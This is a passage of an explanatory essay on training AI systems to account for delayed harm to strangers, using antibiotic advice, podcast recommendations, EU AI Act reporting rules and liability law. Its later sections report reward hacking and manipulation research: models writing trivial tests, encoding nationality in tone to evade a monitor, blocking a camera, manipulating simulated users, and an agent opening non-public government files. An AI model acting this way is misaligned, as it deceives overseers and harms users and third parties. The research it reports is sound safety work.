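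The main training run, on Qwen3.8-27B, was small. It used 64 continuations from 16 saved mornings, and only eight of those mornings produced both successes and failures. Bansal and colleagues compared the model before and after training, over 12 quarters each, at a business they had kept out of training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Times per quarter that it switched protection off | 5.8 | 1.0 |
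| Quarters with a loss above $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Average result per quarter | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

The average improved by $1,489, with a standard error of $1,133, so the true gain could easily be zero. The drop in large losses amounts to two quarters, which could also be chance. The researchers used another business to choose between versions, and their selection rule had favoured the untrained model there. The evidence for a change in behaviour is stronger than the evidence for a change in profit.

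The model also learned less about delayed effects than readers might conclude from the table. Both the trained and untrained versions had instructions to protect every customer from the first day. The researchers had worked out that rule from the records of other businesses, and training made the model follow it more consistently. The untrained model recognised the effects of running out of stock 85% of the time, compared with 86% for the trained model. In its worst quarter, it concluded from a single normal order after a short delivery that protection wasn't worth the money, and it switched protection off 31 times in two days.

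Consistent protection led the trained model to keep too little stock. It spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, compared with GPT-6 Astra's $4,190. Cheaper wholesale offers had been available for about 90% of the trained model's emergency spending.

### Podcasts that people keep playing

The longest real delay among these cases is 60 days, at the streaming service Spotify. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, changed how it recommends podcasts. The old system chose the show that a user was most likely to try. The new one also predicts how many days the user will return to the show over roughly the next two months:

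$$\text{score} = P(\text{user tries the show}) \times (1 + \text{expected return days})$$

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of trying a celebrity interview show and would return to it on two days, but has a 6% chance of trying a daily news show and would return to it on nine. The new system scores the shows 0.3 and 0.6, so it recommends the news show even though the user is less likely to try it. It learns to predict return days from the records of people who first listened to each show at least 60 days earlier.

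Maystre and colleagues tested the change on a banner on the app's home screen, randomly assigning users to different methods. For 37% of users, all the methods picked the same show. Among the rest, the new system raised the time people spent on the recommended show over 60 days by 81%, and the number of days they listened to it by 32%. Fewer people tried the show, so a developer who looked only at the immediate response would have kept the old system.

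A nine-week test used a row of podcast recommendations drawn from tens of thousands of shows. By the eighth week, users of the new system were listening to 1.7% more podcasts overall. This figure is small partly because it includes everything they listened to, most of which had nothing to do with the new recommendations.

Maystre and colleagues compare measuring one recommendation's effect on months of listening to measuring one unhealthy meal's effect on lifetime health. Because the effect is so hard to measure, they credit a recommendation only with later listening to the same show. In their experiments on past data, this reduced the data they needed by a factor of up to 120,000. But it assumes that recommending one show doesn't affect how much people listen to others, which they acknowledge is probably false.

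The simplification seems to have been worth it for podcasts. A similar one for the cough assistant would credit each reply only with what later happened to the user who received it. The data would be far less noisy, but they would leave out all harm to strangers.

Spotify could also check what happened without a recommendation, because for one group of users the system picked a show to promote but never displayed the promotion. These users were about a tenth as likely to discover the show as users who saw the promotion, so the recommendation caused nearly all of the discoveries among users who saw it.

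The 60-day wait was a problem for new shows, which had no long-term results to learn from. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, addressed this by updating the prediction every day as listening data came in. Someone who has already returned to a show several times in the first ten days, for example, is likely to keep returning. In a live test, the method raised 60-day listening per recommendation shown by more than 50% for recently released shows. Spotify later adopted it more widely for podcast recommendations.

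The early data were useful because Spotify already had complete 60-day histories for older shows. When Zhang and colleagues simulated the method without those histories, it did about as badly as waiting for the full 60 days.

Another of their simulations resembles the problem of replacing an AI model before its effects are known. The catalogue always contained 60 shows, and each day a new show replaced the oldest. By the time a show's 60-day results were complete, it was leaving the catalogue. A system that waited for those results did no better than one that used only whether people came back the next day. All the systems produced less listening than always recommending the best show would have, but the shortfall for the system that used partial results was less than half that of either of the others.

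A developer can't watch a resistant infection in a stranger build up day by day. The developer might see the user's antibiotic prescription within a week, but may then have nothing more to observe for years.

### Five conditions for learning from late outcomes

Training on the late outcome was possible in these projects because they met five conditions. The antibiotic example has trouble with all of them.

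| Condition | Forecasts | Simulated wholesaler | Podcasts | Resistant infection in a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody records the outcome | News reports and public websites | The simulator | The app | Only if a laboratory tests for it |
| It arrives by a known date | The next day, or within weeks | Day 89 | Day 60 | No fixed date |
| It can be linked to a stored action | Through the question | Through the saved run | Through the user's account | No link to a conversation |
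| It can be compared with an alternative | One outcome scores every forecast | Replays from the same morning | Random assignment of users | Only by comparing large groups |
| It matters to whoever runs the training | Accuracy is the goal | Profit is the goal | Lasting listening is the goal | Somebody else bears the harm |

A developer could deal with the missing date by choosing a cutoff. Maystre and colleagues chose 60 days because it was long enough for a listening habit to form and short enough for an experiment. An AI developer could count resistant infections over two years and ignore later ones. The total would be too low, but a reward that includes part of the harm may still be better than one that includes none. The 28-day charge in the wholesale simulation could be a model for adding an estimate of the later infections, if anyone knows enough to make one.

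Better records would help, and public health agencies already publish rates of antibiotic resistance. A developer could use them to train a model to forecast next year's rate, as Turtel and colleagues trained theirs on the news. The forecasts might become very accurate without showing how much the assistant contributed to resistance. A forecast is easy to score because it doesn't affect the event, but harm is by definition an effect of the action. To measure it, the developer would need to know, for example, what the rate would be if assistants suggested half as many courses of antibiotics. The developer can't observe that rate unless somebody makes the change.

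It is harder to link outcomes to actions and compare them with alternatives. Spotify could compare individual users because, as Zhang and colleagues assume, one person's podcast recommendations have little effect on anyone else's listening. For infections, a developer would probably have to compare whole towns, which would give a score for each version of the model rather than for each reply. Turtel and colleagues had thousands of outcomes to train on, and even the small wholesale experiment had 64. A developer that compared two versions of an assistant over two years would have one difference, with a wide margin of error. That might be enough to decide which version to keep, but it would be very little to train on.

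Meeting the other conditions costs money, so whether they are met depends partly on whether the outcome matters to whoever runs the training. Spotify kept detailed logs, ran tests for months and accepted fewer first listens because it wanted people to keep listening. An AI developer that did the same for antibiotic resistance would pay for the study and might end up with lower user ratings, while most of the benefit would go to people who had never used its product.

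In the wholesale simulation, the restaurants are third parties. Apart from a 5% compensation payment, their losses from short deliveries affect the agent's profit only if they respond by ordering less. While developing the agent's instructions, Bansal and colleagues added a limit on stock and a rule to protect every customer from the first day. When customers reacted to short deliveries and suppliers stayed reliable, the average result improved by $10,616. When customers reacted but the cheapest supplier became unreliable, it improved by about $5,300. When customers put up with short deliveries, it fell by $9,346. These averages come from only a few quarters each, and the limit on stock may explain part of the change. Still, an agent rewarded for profit has much more reason to look after outsiders who can take their business elsewhere than those who can't.

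People who catch resistant infections have no orders with the assistant's developer that they could cut in response. A public health service that trained its own assistant would have a stronger reason to care about them, since it would pay for their treatment. It would also hold many of their hospital records, but would still have to work out which infections the assistant had helped to cause.

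## Reports, monitoring and liability as a slower route

Harm can also affect how later models behave without being used as a reward signal in training. People who are harmed complain, someone collects the complaints and finds a pattern, and the developer changes the training data, the written principles or the product.

Reports, monitoring and liability can work once people learn that a certain kind of advice does harm, even if nobody can trace an infection to one reply among millions. Doctors discovered the harm from DES in much the same way, after one patient's family mentioned the drug. A written rule against the harmful advice still applies after the developer replaces the model. But some information is lost at each step, and harm to strangers may never be reported.

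### Noticing the harm and finding somewhere to report it

The people closest to a conversation are the most likely to suspect the AI system, because users see its replies and their families may see how those replies affect them. Dai, Raji and colleagues, who propose a reporting system for AI, give the example of someone reporting that a model has spent two weeks calling their partner a "chosen one".

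The patient with a resistant infection has no such clue, because the infection looks the same whether or not an assistant played a part, and the patient has never met the user. Labels wouldn't help either, because the patient doesn't deal with the AI system or see what it generates. The EU's transparency rules, which began to apply in August 2026 according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, are meant for people who do.

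Even someone who suspected an assistant of causing harm would find that companies have built their feedback tools for users. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a joint project with eBay, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features. Eight had no way to give feedback on those features. The other 32 mostly offered a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, often with a list of possible complaints. Those lists always covered output quality, but only sometimes harm, bias or offensive content. Few products let users comment on a whole conversation, where slowly accumulating harm would show.

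The researchers also gave 13 eBay users imaginary problems to report. Some of those with serious problems skipped the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and searched the menus instead, especially if they thought the buttons were a simple vote. A third party never sees the buttons, because they appear beside a reply shown only to the user. A third party could write to the company, but would have to know which company it was.

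### Telling a pattern from chance

One complaint seldom shows whether a system has a general fault. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026), a proposal dating from 2025, calls for a permanent channel through which people can report bad experiences with a particular AI system. An administrator would pool the reports over time and act when they reveal a problem. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a regulator or charity. People who never used the system but were affected by it could also be allowed to report. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

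Dai and colleagues' main model is VAERS, the American system for reporting side effects of vaccines. Its staff look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. Doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination, and later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the extra risk was in younger men. The American consumer-finance regulator, by contrast, forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply. Academics have found troubling patterns in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from them.

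Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, work out how an administrator could separate a pattern from chance. Their test asks whether a group $G$ files more than its share of the reports:

$$\mu_G > \beta\,\mu_G^0$$

Here $\mu_G^0$ is the group's share of everyone eligible to report, $\mu_G$ is its share of the reports, and $\beta$ is how over-represented the group must be to cause concern. An administrator who repeats an ordinary significance test after every report will eventually mistake chance variation for a real pattern. One of the paper's two solutions uses *e-values*, which work like a running bet that the pattern is not due to chance.

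Suppose care-home residents make up 10% of an assistant's users and $\beta$ is 1.75, so the administrator is testing whether they file more than 17.5% of reports. A simple version of the bet starts with a score of 1, which doubles with each report from a resident and falls by about 21% with each report from anyone else. If the residents' true share of reports is 17.5% or less, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the administrator checks. If the true share is 35%, the score typically takes about 35 reports to reach 20. Testing 20 groups at once would raise the threshold to 400 and the wait to about 70 reports.

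Care-home residents might complain more readily than other people. If they file at most $b$ times the average number of reports per case of harm, their rate of harm is at least $\beta/b$ times the average. If $b$ is 1.25, a group that passes the test suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as the whole population. On real data about vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, the method found groups already known to suffer more harm, using only a fraction of the data that had first revealed the problem.

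The test would miss a harm that fell equally on everybody. If all groups have the same risk and report it equally readily, each group's share of the reports matches its share of the population, and no score rises. Comparing the total number of reports with a normal year, as VAERS staff do, could reveal such a harm. But this still depends on people sending reports, and a 2% rise in ordinary infections would be hard to distinguish from a bad winter.

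### Turning a finding into a different model

Finding a pattern of harm doesn't oblige the developer to act on it. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, collected reports from YouTube users and found that the site's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the videos they regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether the findings had led it to change its algorithm. An outside organisation that runs a reporting scheme can't change the model and may run out of money, while a developer that runs its own scheme can make changes but can also keep the findings to itself.

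Publicity can help, as it did when OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. Dai and colleagues compare that case with Reddit posts from about the same time about people whose long conversations with ChatGPT seemed to have fed severe delusions. Those posts produced no comparable public response. The delusions were probably harder to fix, but Dai and colleagues suspect that the way the complaints reached the company also mattered. Likes and reposts on Twitter had shown that many people shared the complaint about flattery, while the Reddit posts read as individual stories.

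A developer that acts on a finding must turn it into something a model can learn. It might add a principle against suggesting antibiotics for coughs that are probably viral, and have a judging model apply it to every reply. The principle sets the direction of the change, but someone still has to decide how far to go. That depends on how many needless courses of antibiotics are acceptable to avoid one missed pneumonia, and complaints don't provide that figure. Complaints are also a poor guide to whether the principle worked, since they can fall because people have stopped sending them.

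### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act makes parts of this process compulsory for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and regulated products. According to Recital 155, the aim is for providers to take account of experience with their systems when improving them.

These duties are still some way off. Under the Act as amended in July 2026, the rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I apply from 2 August 2028. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same two dates for incident reporting. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that the delay covers the chapter that defines high-risk systems and sets their requirements, not the chapter on monitoring and incidents, but providers can hardly report on high-risk systems before the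 definition applies.

The monitoring duty in the European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to actively collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for monitoring plans. The Act defines "performance" as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a pricing program that raises a petrol station's profits counts as performing well, whatever drivers pay. Providers must also use the data to check that they still meet the Act's other requirements, including managing risks to health, so a determined regulator could ask them to look beyond performance.

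The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission's *Article 73* sets the deadlines for reporting such incidents.

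General-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, come under a separate duty, which the European Commission (2025) left out of its draft guidance on high-risk systems. The Act's obligations for these models have applied since August 2025. A general assistant that answers questions about coughs is more likely to fall under this duty. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, gives the deadlines in the right-hand column.

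| Event | High-risk system | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

For high-risk systems, these limits run from the day the provider, or in some cases the business using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The provider must report sooner if it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, or if it suspects a causal link after a death.

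"Indirectly" is broad enough that a stranger's death from a resistant infection could in principle qualify. But if careless advice raises the number of such infections by 2%, the chance that it caused any particular one is only about 2%. No single case then gives the provider good reason to report, and the overall rise has no date, place or named victim. The Act's category of *widespread infringements* comes closer. It covers harm to the "collective interests of individuals" in several countries, and providers of high-risk systems must report it within two days. But it requires a breach of EU law, and poor advice about a cough may not be one.

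Legislators could write a reporting duty that covers trends. EU law on medical devices already requires manufacturers to report statistically significant increases in certain less serious incidents. But a manufacturer can count only the incidents that somebody has linked to its device.

*Article 85* of the EU AI Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act. A rejected job applicant who knows that the employer used screening software might have such grounds, but a patient with a resistant infection would not.

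After reporting an incident, a provider must investigate and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This helps when the harm comes quickly, but if the harm comes years later, the provider may have withdrawn the system long before anyone thinks of examining it.

### Three months for an event with logs

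Reporting can be slow even when an incident can be identified without statistical analysis. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government in September.

This was a discrete event on a single website, and it left logs. Even so, the company didn't learn of it for about two months, and the government didn't learn of it for roughly another month. A deadline like the EU's could have shortened only the second delay, because it runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. Resistant infections leave no log linking them to an assistant, so the company might never find out.

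### Liability as a price

Courts can put pressure on developers without telling them how to build a model. Kolt doubts that conventional monitoring and enforcement will work well for AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. He names liability among the principles that new legal and technical infrastructure should support. If a developer has to pay for the harm its product does to third parties, that harm becomes one of its business costs.

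In the original cough example, suggesting antibiotics earned 0.9 from the user and did 0.4 of harm to strangers, while advice to wait earned 0.6. If those units were money, a developer that paid for all the harm would prefer advice to wait, by 0.6 to 0.5. If only one victim in ten recovered damages, the developer would expect to pay 0.04 and would still prefer antibiotics, by 0.86 to 0.6. It would prefer advice to wait only if it had to pay for more than three-quarters of the harm.

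Damages would come years too late to train the model that gave the advice. But the prospect of paying them would give developers a reason to fund town-level studies, keep better records and test new versions for harm to third parties, which they otherwise have little commercial motive to do.

To win damages, a claimant normally has to show that the defendant's conduct more probably than not caused the injury. If the only evidence is statistical, this roughly requires a relative risk above 2. At a relative risk of 1.02, all the claims fail and the developer pays nothing for the infections it did cause. At 2.5, the probability of causation is 60%, so 1,000 claimants could all win although the advice caused only 600 of their infections. Courts could instead award each claimant a share of the damages equal to the probability of causation, which would bring the total close to the harm done. But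 this would require many small payments, and at a relative risk of 1.02 few people would sue, because each would receive only about 2% of the cost of an infection.

### When nobody knows who made the pill

The best-known exception to the usual rule came from a case about the drug DES, *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). A woman whose mother had taken DES sued several of its manufacturers in California. About 200 companies had made the drug, many to the same formula, and after so many years she couldn't identify which one had made her mother's pills. She would have lost under the usual rule, as would most other daughters in her position.

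The California Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed by a vote of four to three. It held that if a claimant sued companies that together had made a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken, each company would be liable for a share of the damages equal to its share of the market. A company could avoid liability by proving that it couldn't have made the pills her mother took. Over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm it had caused, even though nobody could match a company to a patient. Courts in several other states refused to adopt the rule.

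There is a reasonable case for extending market-share liability to AI developers. The patient in another city is as blameless as the DES daughters and has even less chance of finding out which product was involved. Developers hold detailed usage records, so a court could estimate their shares of the relevant conversations more easily than it could reconstruct drug sales from the 1950s. Without a rule like this, a developer whose product does a little harm to each of many people would probably pay for almost none of it.

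The main objection is that in *Sindell* the claimant couldn't name the manufacturer, but the drug was known and was a plausible cause of her injuries. With a resistant infection, nobody knows whether any AI assistant was involved, as opposed to a doctor, a farm or a hospital with poor hygiene. Dividing the damages among AI developers by market share would assume that an assistant was involved. The rule would make more sense for an injury that only AI systems cause.

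Assistants also differ from one another far more than DES pills did. Suppose two developers each have half the market, and one developer's assistant gives careless advice about 10% of coughs and the other's about 1%. The first assistant accounts for about 91% of the bad advice, yet under a market-share rule each developer pays half, so the more careful developer gets little reward. Both might also protect themselves by refusing to discuss antibiotics, which would be bad for users with pneumonia.

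Courts could reduce the unfairness by basing each developer's share on how much careless advice its models gave rather than on its sales. This would be easier with AI than with drugs, because an expert could ask every model the same thousand questions about coughs and count the careless replies. Developers would have to keep their old models usable for as long as claims might arrive, which for DES would have meant at least twenty years.

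## Whether AI systems should be trained on their long-run effects

Complaints, studies and lawsuits change a model only after people decide what it should learn from them. A developer that managed to measure a model's long-run effects could skip that step and include them directly in the training reward. Researchers disagree about whether this would be wise.

### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

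The case for training AI systems on their long-run effects starts with the developer's mistakes. If a developer wrongly believes that some kind of advice is harmless, its annotators and judging model will probably share the mistake, and collecting more of their ratings won't expose it. Whether strangers fall ill doesn't depend on what the developer believes, so the mistake will last unless information about outcomes reaches the developer. Most people in the dispute could accept this much, but they disagree about whether to use outcomes as a reward.

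In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, propose replacing most human ratings with *grounded rewards*, signals that come from the agent's environment. They call ratings "human prejudgement" because an expert approves or rejects an action without seeing what it leads to. A health assistant's reward could instead combine the user's heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's could be the student's exam results. People can still supply the signal, but only after the event, for example by reporting whether a cake tasted good.

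Silver and Sutton also want agents to learn in a continuous stream over months or years. Agents could then learn to take a step that brings no immediate benefit, or even a loss, if it helps later. This would remove the episode boundary that keeps a distant infection from affecting ordinary training.

Their argument is mainly about ability. Raters can't reward a strategy whose merits they don't see, so training on ratings limits what an agent can discover. For the same reason, raters can't penalize harms they don't see.

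Silver and Sutton expect developers to choose some rewards badly, and propose correcting them by trial and error. A neural network would combine signals from the environment into a reward that suits the user's goal, and the combination would be adjusted according to how satisfied the user was. If an agent pursued a bad target, such as making as many paperclips as possible, the reward would be changed in response to signs of human concern before the damage became extreme. They concede that this approach offers no guarantee, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

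The proposal is weaker for strangers than for users, because its top-level goal is user feedback and the stranger with the infection gives none. Measuring a real outcome also doesn't show who caused it. One of the proposal's examples is a scientific agent rewarded for measured levels of carbon dioxide, but a single agent's effect on the atmosphere couldn't be separated from everyone else's, just as one assistant's effect on the national resistance rate can't be.

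### A reason to change whatever is measured

The first objection is that an agent rewarded for a distant outcome has a reason to influence whatever determines its score, including the people who supply it. Researchers identified this problem in recommendation systems before chatbots were common. A system trained to predict clicks on a news site can improve its score by modeling readers more accurately or by changing them so that they are easier to predict.

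*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied when a learning system would take the second route. In one test, an agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowered its reward by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. An agent that maximized only its current reward should never cooperate, and simple short-sighted learners mostly didn't.

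The short-sighted learners' behaviour changed when the researchers added an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Each learner was still short-sighted, but the outer loop kept those that had happened to invest in the future. Q-learning, another short-sighted method, cooperated in three of five runs without an outer loop.

In a toy news recommender, the outer loop made predictions more accurate but also changed the simulated readers' interests faster and further. Krueger and colleagues had designed those interests to be changeable, so the result shows that training can exploit such an effect but doesn't show how large the effect is on a real site. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from the changes it had made earlier, largely solved the problem in the simple tests but worked poorly in the recommender.

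The outer loop matters for AI developers because they run one too. A company that releases several versions of an assistant and keeps the one with the best results over two years is selecting for long-run effects, even if it trained every version on single replies.

Later work considered people whose preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would enjoy them once he believed them. Showing him the first one scores −100, by his own judgement at the time, and showing him each later one scores +100. Over one step, the highest-scoring choice is to show him none. Over three steps, showing him one each time scores 100 in total, compared with 0 for showing him none.

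Carroll and colleagues show that, under weak conditions, a long enough horizon always creates some incentive to influence the user, although a shorter one can create different incentives. Scoring everything by the user's original preferences doesn't solve the problem either. If the user believed in conspiracy theories at the start, the highest-scoring policy would keep them believing. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, and each either risked unwanted influence or was too cautious to be practical. When Williams, Carroll and colleagues later trained language models on simulated users' ratings, the models learned to manipulate those users.

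Rewards based on harm to strangers have a similar weakness, because the assistant can influence how much of the harm is recorded. Suppose a developer penalises an assistant for every resistant infection that hospitals record in a region. A widely used assistant also talks to some of the people who fall ill, and it could tell them not to bother with a laboratory test. If 100 people have resistant infections and 60 get tested, the assistant is penalised for 60. If careless advice raises the number of infections to 110 but only half get tested, the penalty falls to 55.

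Training might well teach a system to advise against testing before it teaches it to advise against antibiotics, because discouraging tests lowers the count within days. Advice against antibiotics takes years to lower the count, and the effect is hard to detect.

A defender of outcome rewards can answer that the developer should use a measurement that the assistant cannot influence. For example, a health service could test a random sample of hospital patients, regardless of what their assistants had told them. That would help a good deal, but it would still miss people an assistant had persuaded to stay at home.

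### Short steps and a far-sighted overseer

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a more general remedy. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to care only about the score for its next step, and let an overseer supply the long view. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step $t$ that maximises the expected return up to the end of the episode. MONA chooses the one that maximises

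$$r^{I}(s_t,a_t) + r^{A}(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward, and $r^{A}$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer in advance. A step that sets up a later trick receives no extra reward if the trick works.

The target is *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high score through an unwanted strategy that takes at least two steps, none of which is enough by itself. Farquhar and colleagues built three small environments where this could happen.

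In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. A judging model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write trivial tests and then poor code that passed them. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on a separate set of tests.

The second environment comes closest to harm to a third party. A model working for a lender had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical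 finances with suspicion, and a monitor that checked for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. The MONA model got about the best score possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

The third was a grid in which the agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode once it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined published results in which an agent using a neural network cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and never with MONA.

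MONA relies on the overseer's foresight, which limits what a system can learn. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfect overseer would lead to the best possible policy, but no real overseer is perfect. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see the point of the move wouldn't have approved it, so a system trained with MONA would probably never have learned it.

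Heath replaced the grid's ideal overseer with one that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The agent never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the ideal overseer. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original experiments, so the low figure may be due more to the short training than to the use of a learned overseer.

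In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA's drawbacks outweighed its benefits for the systems of the day, because developers could probably still detect and correct those systems' cheating. They intended MONA for much more capable systems.

For strangers, the more serious drawback is that the approval must not depend on what the action led to. The researchers tested what happens when it does by letting a frozen copy of the model finish each case in the loan environment and using its result as the approval. The trained model soon learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy, and the cheating came back. They raise the same concern about Liang and colleagues' hindsight simulation. They accept that it addresses flattery within one reply, but think foresight would be safer for very capable systems.

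MONA would therefore exclude the resistant infection from the reward by design. It also wouldn't stop an assistant from suggesting antibiotics for a cough, because that takes a single reply, which MONA will reinforce if the overseer thinks it is harmless.

The overseer can still learn from outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the overseer could commission a research team before judging an action, and that team could study the effects of earlier models' advice. The new model would then learn from a published finding about antibiotics, not from a score that its own replies could change. This seems to me the most promising compromise, but Krueger and colleagues' outer loop shows a weakness in it. If developers keep using the findings to decide which models to keep, they may slowly select for models that produce favourable findings. That would take years and many human decisions, so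 people would at least have time to notice.

### Learning only after someone is hurt

A second objection, which applies even if nobody can tamper with the outcome, is that a system has to do harm before it can learn from it. This is tolerable when the harm is small and reversible, but not when it is death or permanent injury. An example of tolerable harm is a navigation assistant sending too many drivers down a quiet street, because the traffic shows up within days and a new rule can remove it.

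Delay makes this much worse, because the harmful action continues while everyone waits for its results. Estimates of how many pregnant women took DES, and of their daughters' risk, imply that the drug caused 1,000 to 2,000 of the rare cancers. Nearly all of these daughters had been exposed before anybody had an outcome to learn from, so a reward signal in 1970 could have protected only the last of them.

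The plan to correct bad rewards when people become concerned has the same difficulty. Farquhar and colleagues point out that fixing behaviour after the event requires someone to recognise it as bad, design a fix and replace the system before serious damage occurs. Silver and Sutton assume this is possible in their paperclip example, where people can see the paperclips piling up. The daughters exposed to DES, however, looked healthy for two decades.

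Supporters of outcome rewards can fairly reply that the harm will often happen anyway. Doctors prescribed DES because they thought it was safe, not to find out what it did. Ignoring the results after people have been hurt protects nobody and leaves the next group exposed to the same harm.

That reply justifies learning from accidents, but not exposing people to risk in order to learn, which reinforcement learning sometimes does by design. A system has to vary its actions to find out which work better, and Silver and Sutton hope for agents that explore behaviour radically different from what people would try. Medical trials also expose people to unknown risks, but researchers get their consent and stop the trial if early results are bad. People outside a conversation can't consent to an experiment they don't know about, and with a five-year delay there are no early results to show that it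 should stop.

### What the record already contains

Perhaps assistants don't need to learn from the outcomes of their own actions, because they can learn from what people have already learned. Medical journals, court reports and histories describe a great many ways people have harmed strangers. A language model trained on them starts with far more knowledge of these harms than any single system could gain by trial and error.

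For known harms, this objection is strong. Nobody needs to run the antibiotic experiment again, and chatbots already do well on written prescribing cases. The remaining problem is getting models to use what they know. Training on user ratings can reward them for not doing so. Bansal and colleagues also found that models running a simulated business rarely acted in time on a delayed harm, even when they had written down its cause. An outcome reward might help, but so might a rule to apply the knowledge, which requires no further infections.

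New harms are a harder test. In 1950, no journal had reported that DES caused cancer in the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. Silver and Sutton argue more broadly that an agent trained only on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem as the work of spirits, and would have no way to find out that it was wrong without contact with the world.

Yet long before anyone knew that DES caused cancer, studies had found that it didn't work. A careful reader of those studies could have concluded that doctors should stop prescribing such a powerful hormone to pregnant women. Even when a harm is still unknown, there are sometimes warning signs, such as a treatment that doesn't work or a large number of people exposed at once.

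It is uncertain how often this would work. Asking a current chatbot about DES proves nothing, because its training data includes the harm the drug turned out to cause. A better test would ask a model trained only on text from before 1960 which drugs of the time deserved more caution. The test would also have to count false alarms, since a model that flagged every new drug would have been right about DES but wrong about many useful medicines.

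The record also grows as researchers publish new findings. A developer can train the next model on them, and an assistant that can search the web may find them within days. Learning from the record avoids rewarding a model for its own outcomes, but each finding still depends on somebody having measured what happened to people.

### Duties that don't wait for feedback

People generally take care around strangers without waiting for feedback. A driver who has never hit a child still slows down outside a school. Negligence is judged in a similar way, by whether a reasonable person would have foreseen a risk to others at the time and taken precautions against it. The driver can foresee the risk without knowing which child might step into the road.

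An AI system could have fixed duties, such as never recommending antibiotics for a cough when there are no signs of a bacterial infection. The duty applies when the system acts, so no one has to record who later fell ill or work out how much each reply contributed. It also gives the system no incentive to influence hospitals or laboratories.

Such duties limit what a principal can ask for. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months on a retail website, and asks whether the instruction carries implicit limits. If duties to outsiders are fixed, the instruction does carry limits, and the user can't waive those duties on other people's behalf.

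Requiring harm to be foreseeable can leave victims without compensation, though. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), railway employees helping a passenger onto a moving train knocked a parcel out of his arms. It contained fireworks, and the explosion brought down a set of scales on Helen Palsgraf, standing some distance away. New York's highest court ruled against her by four votes to three, because nobody could have foreseen that the parcel endangered her. The dissenting judges thought that people owe a duty of care to everyone their carelessness might hurt, whether or not they could foresee that particular victim. Palsgraf was in much the same position as the patient with the infection, because the employees were serving somebody else and harmed her in a way they hadn't considered.

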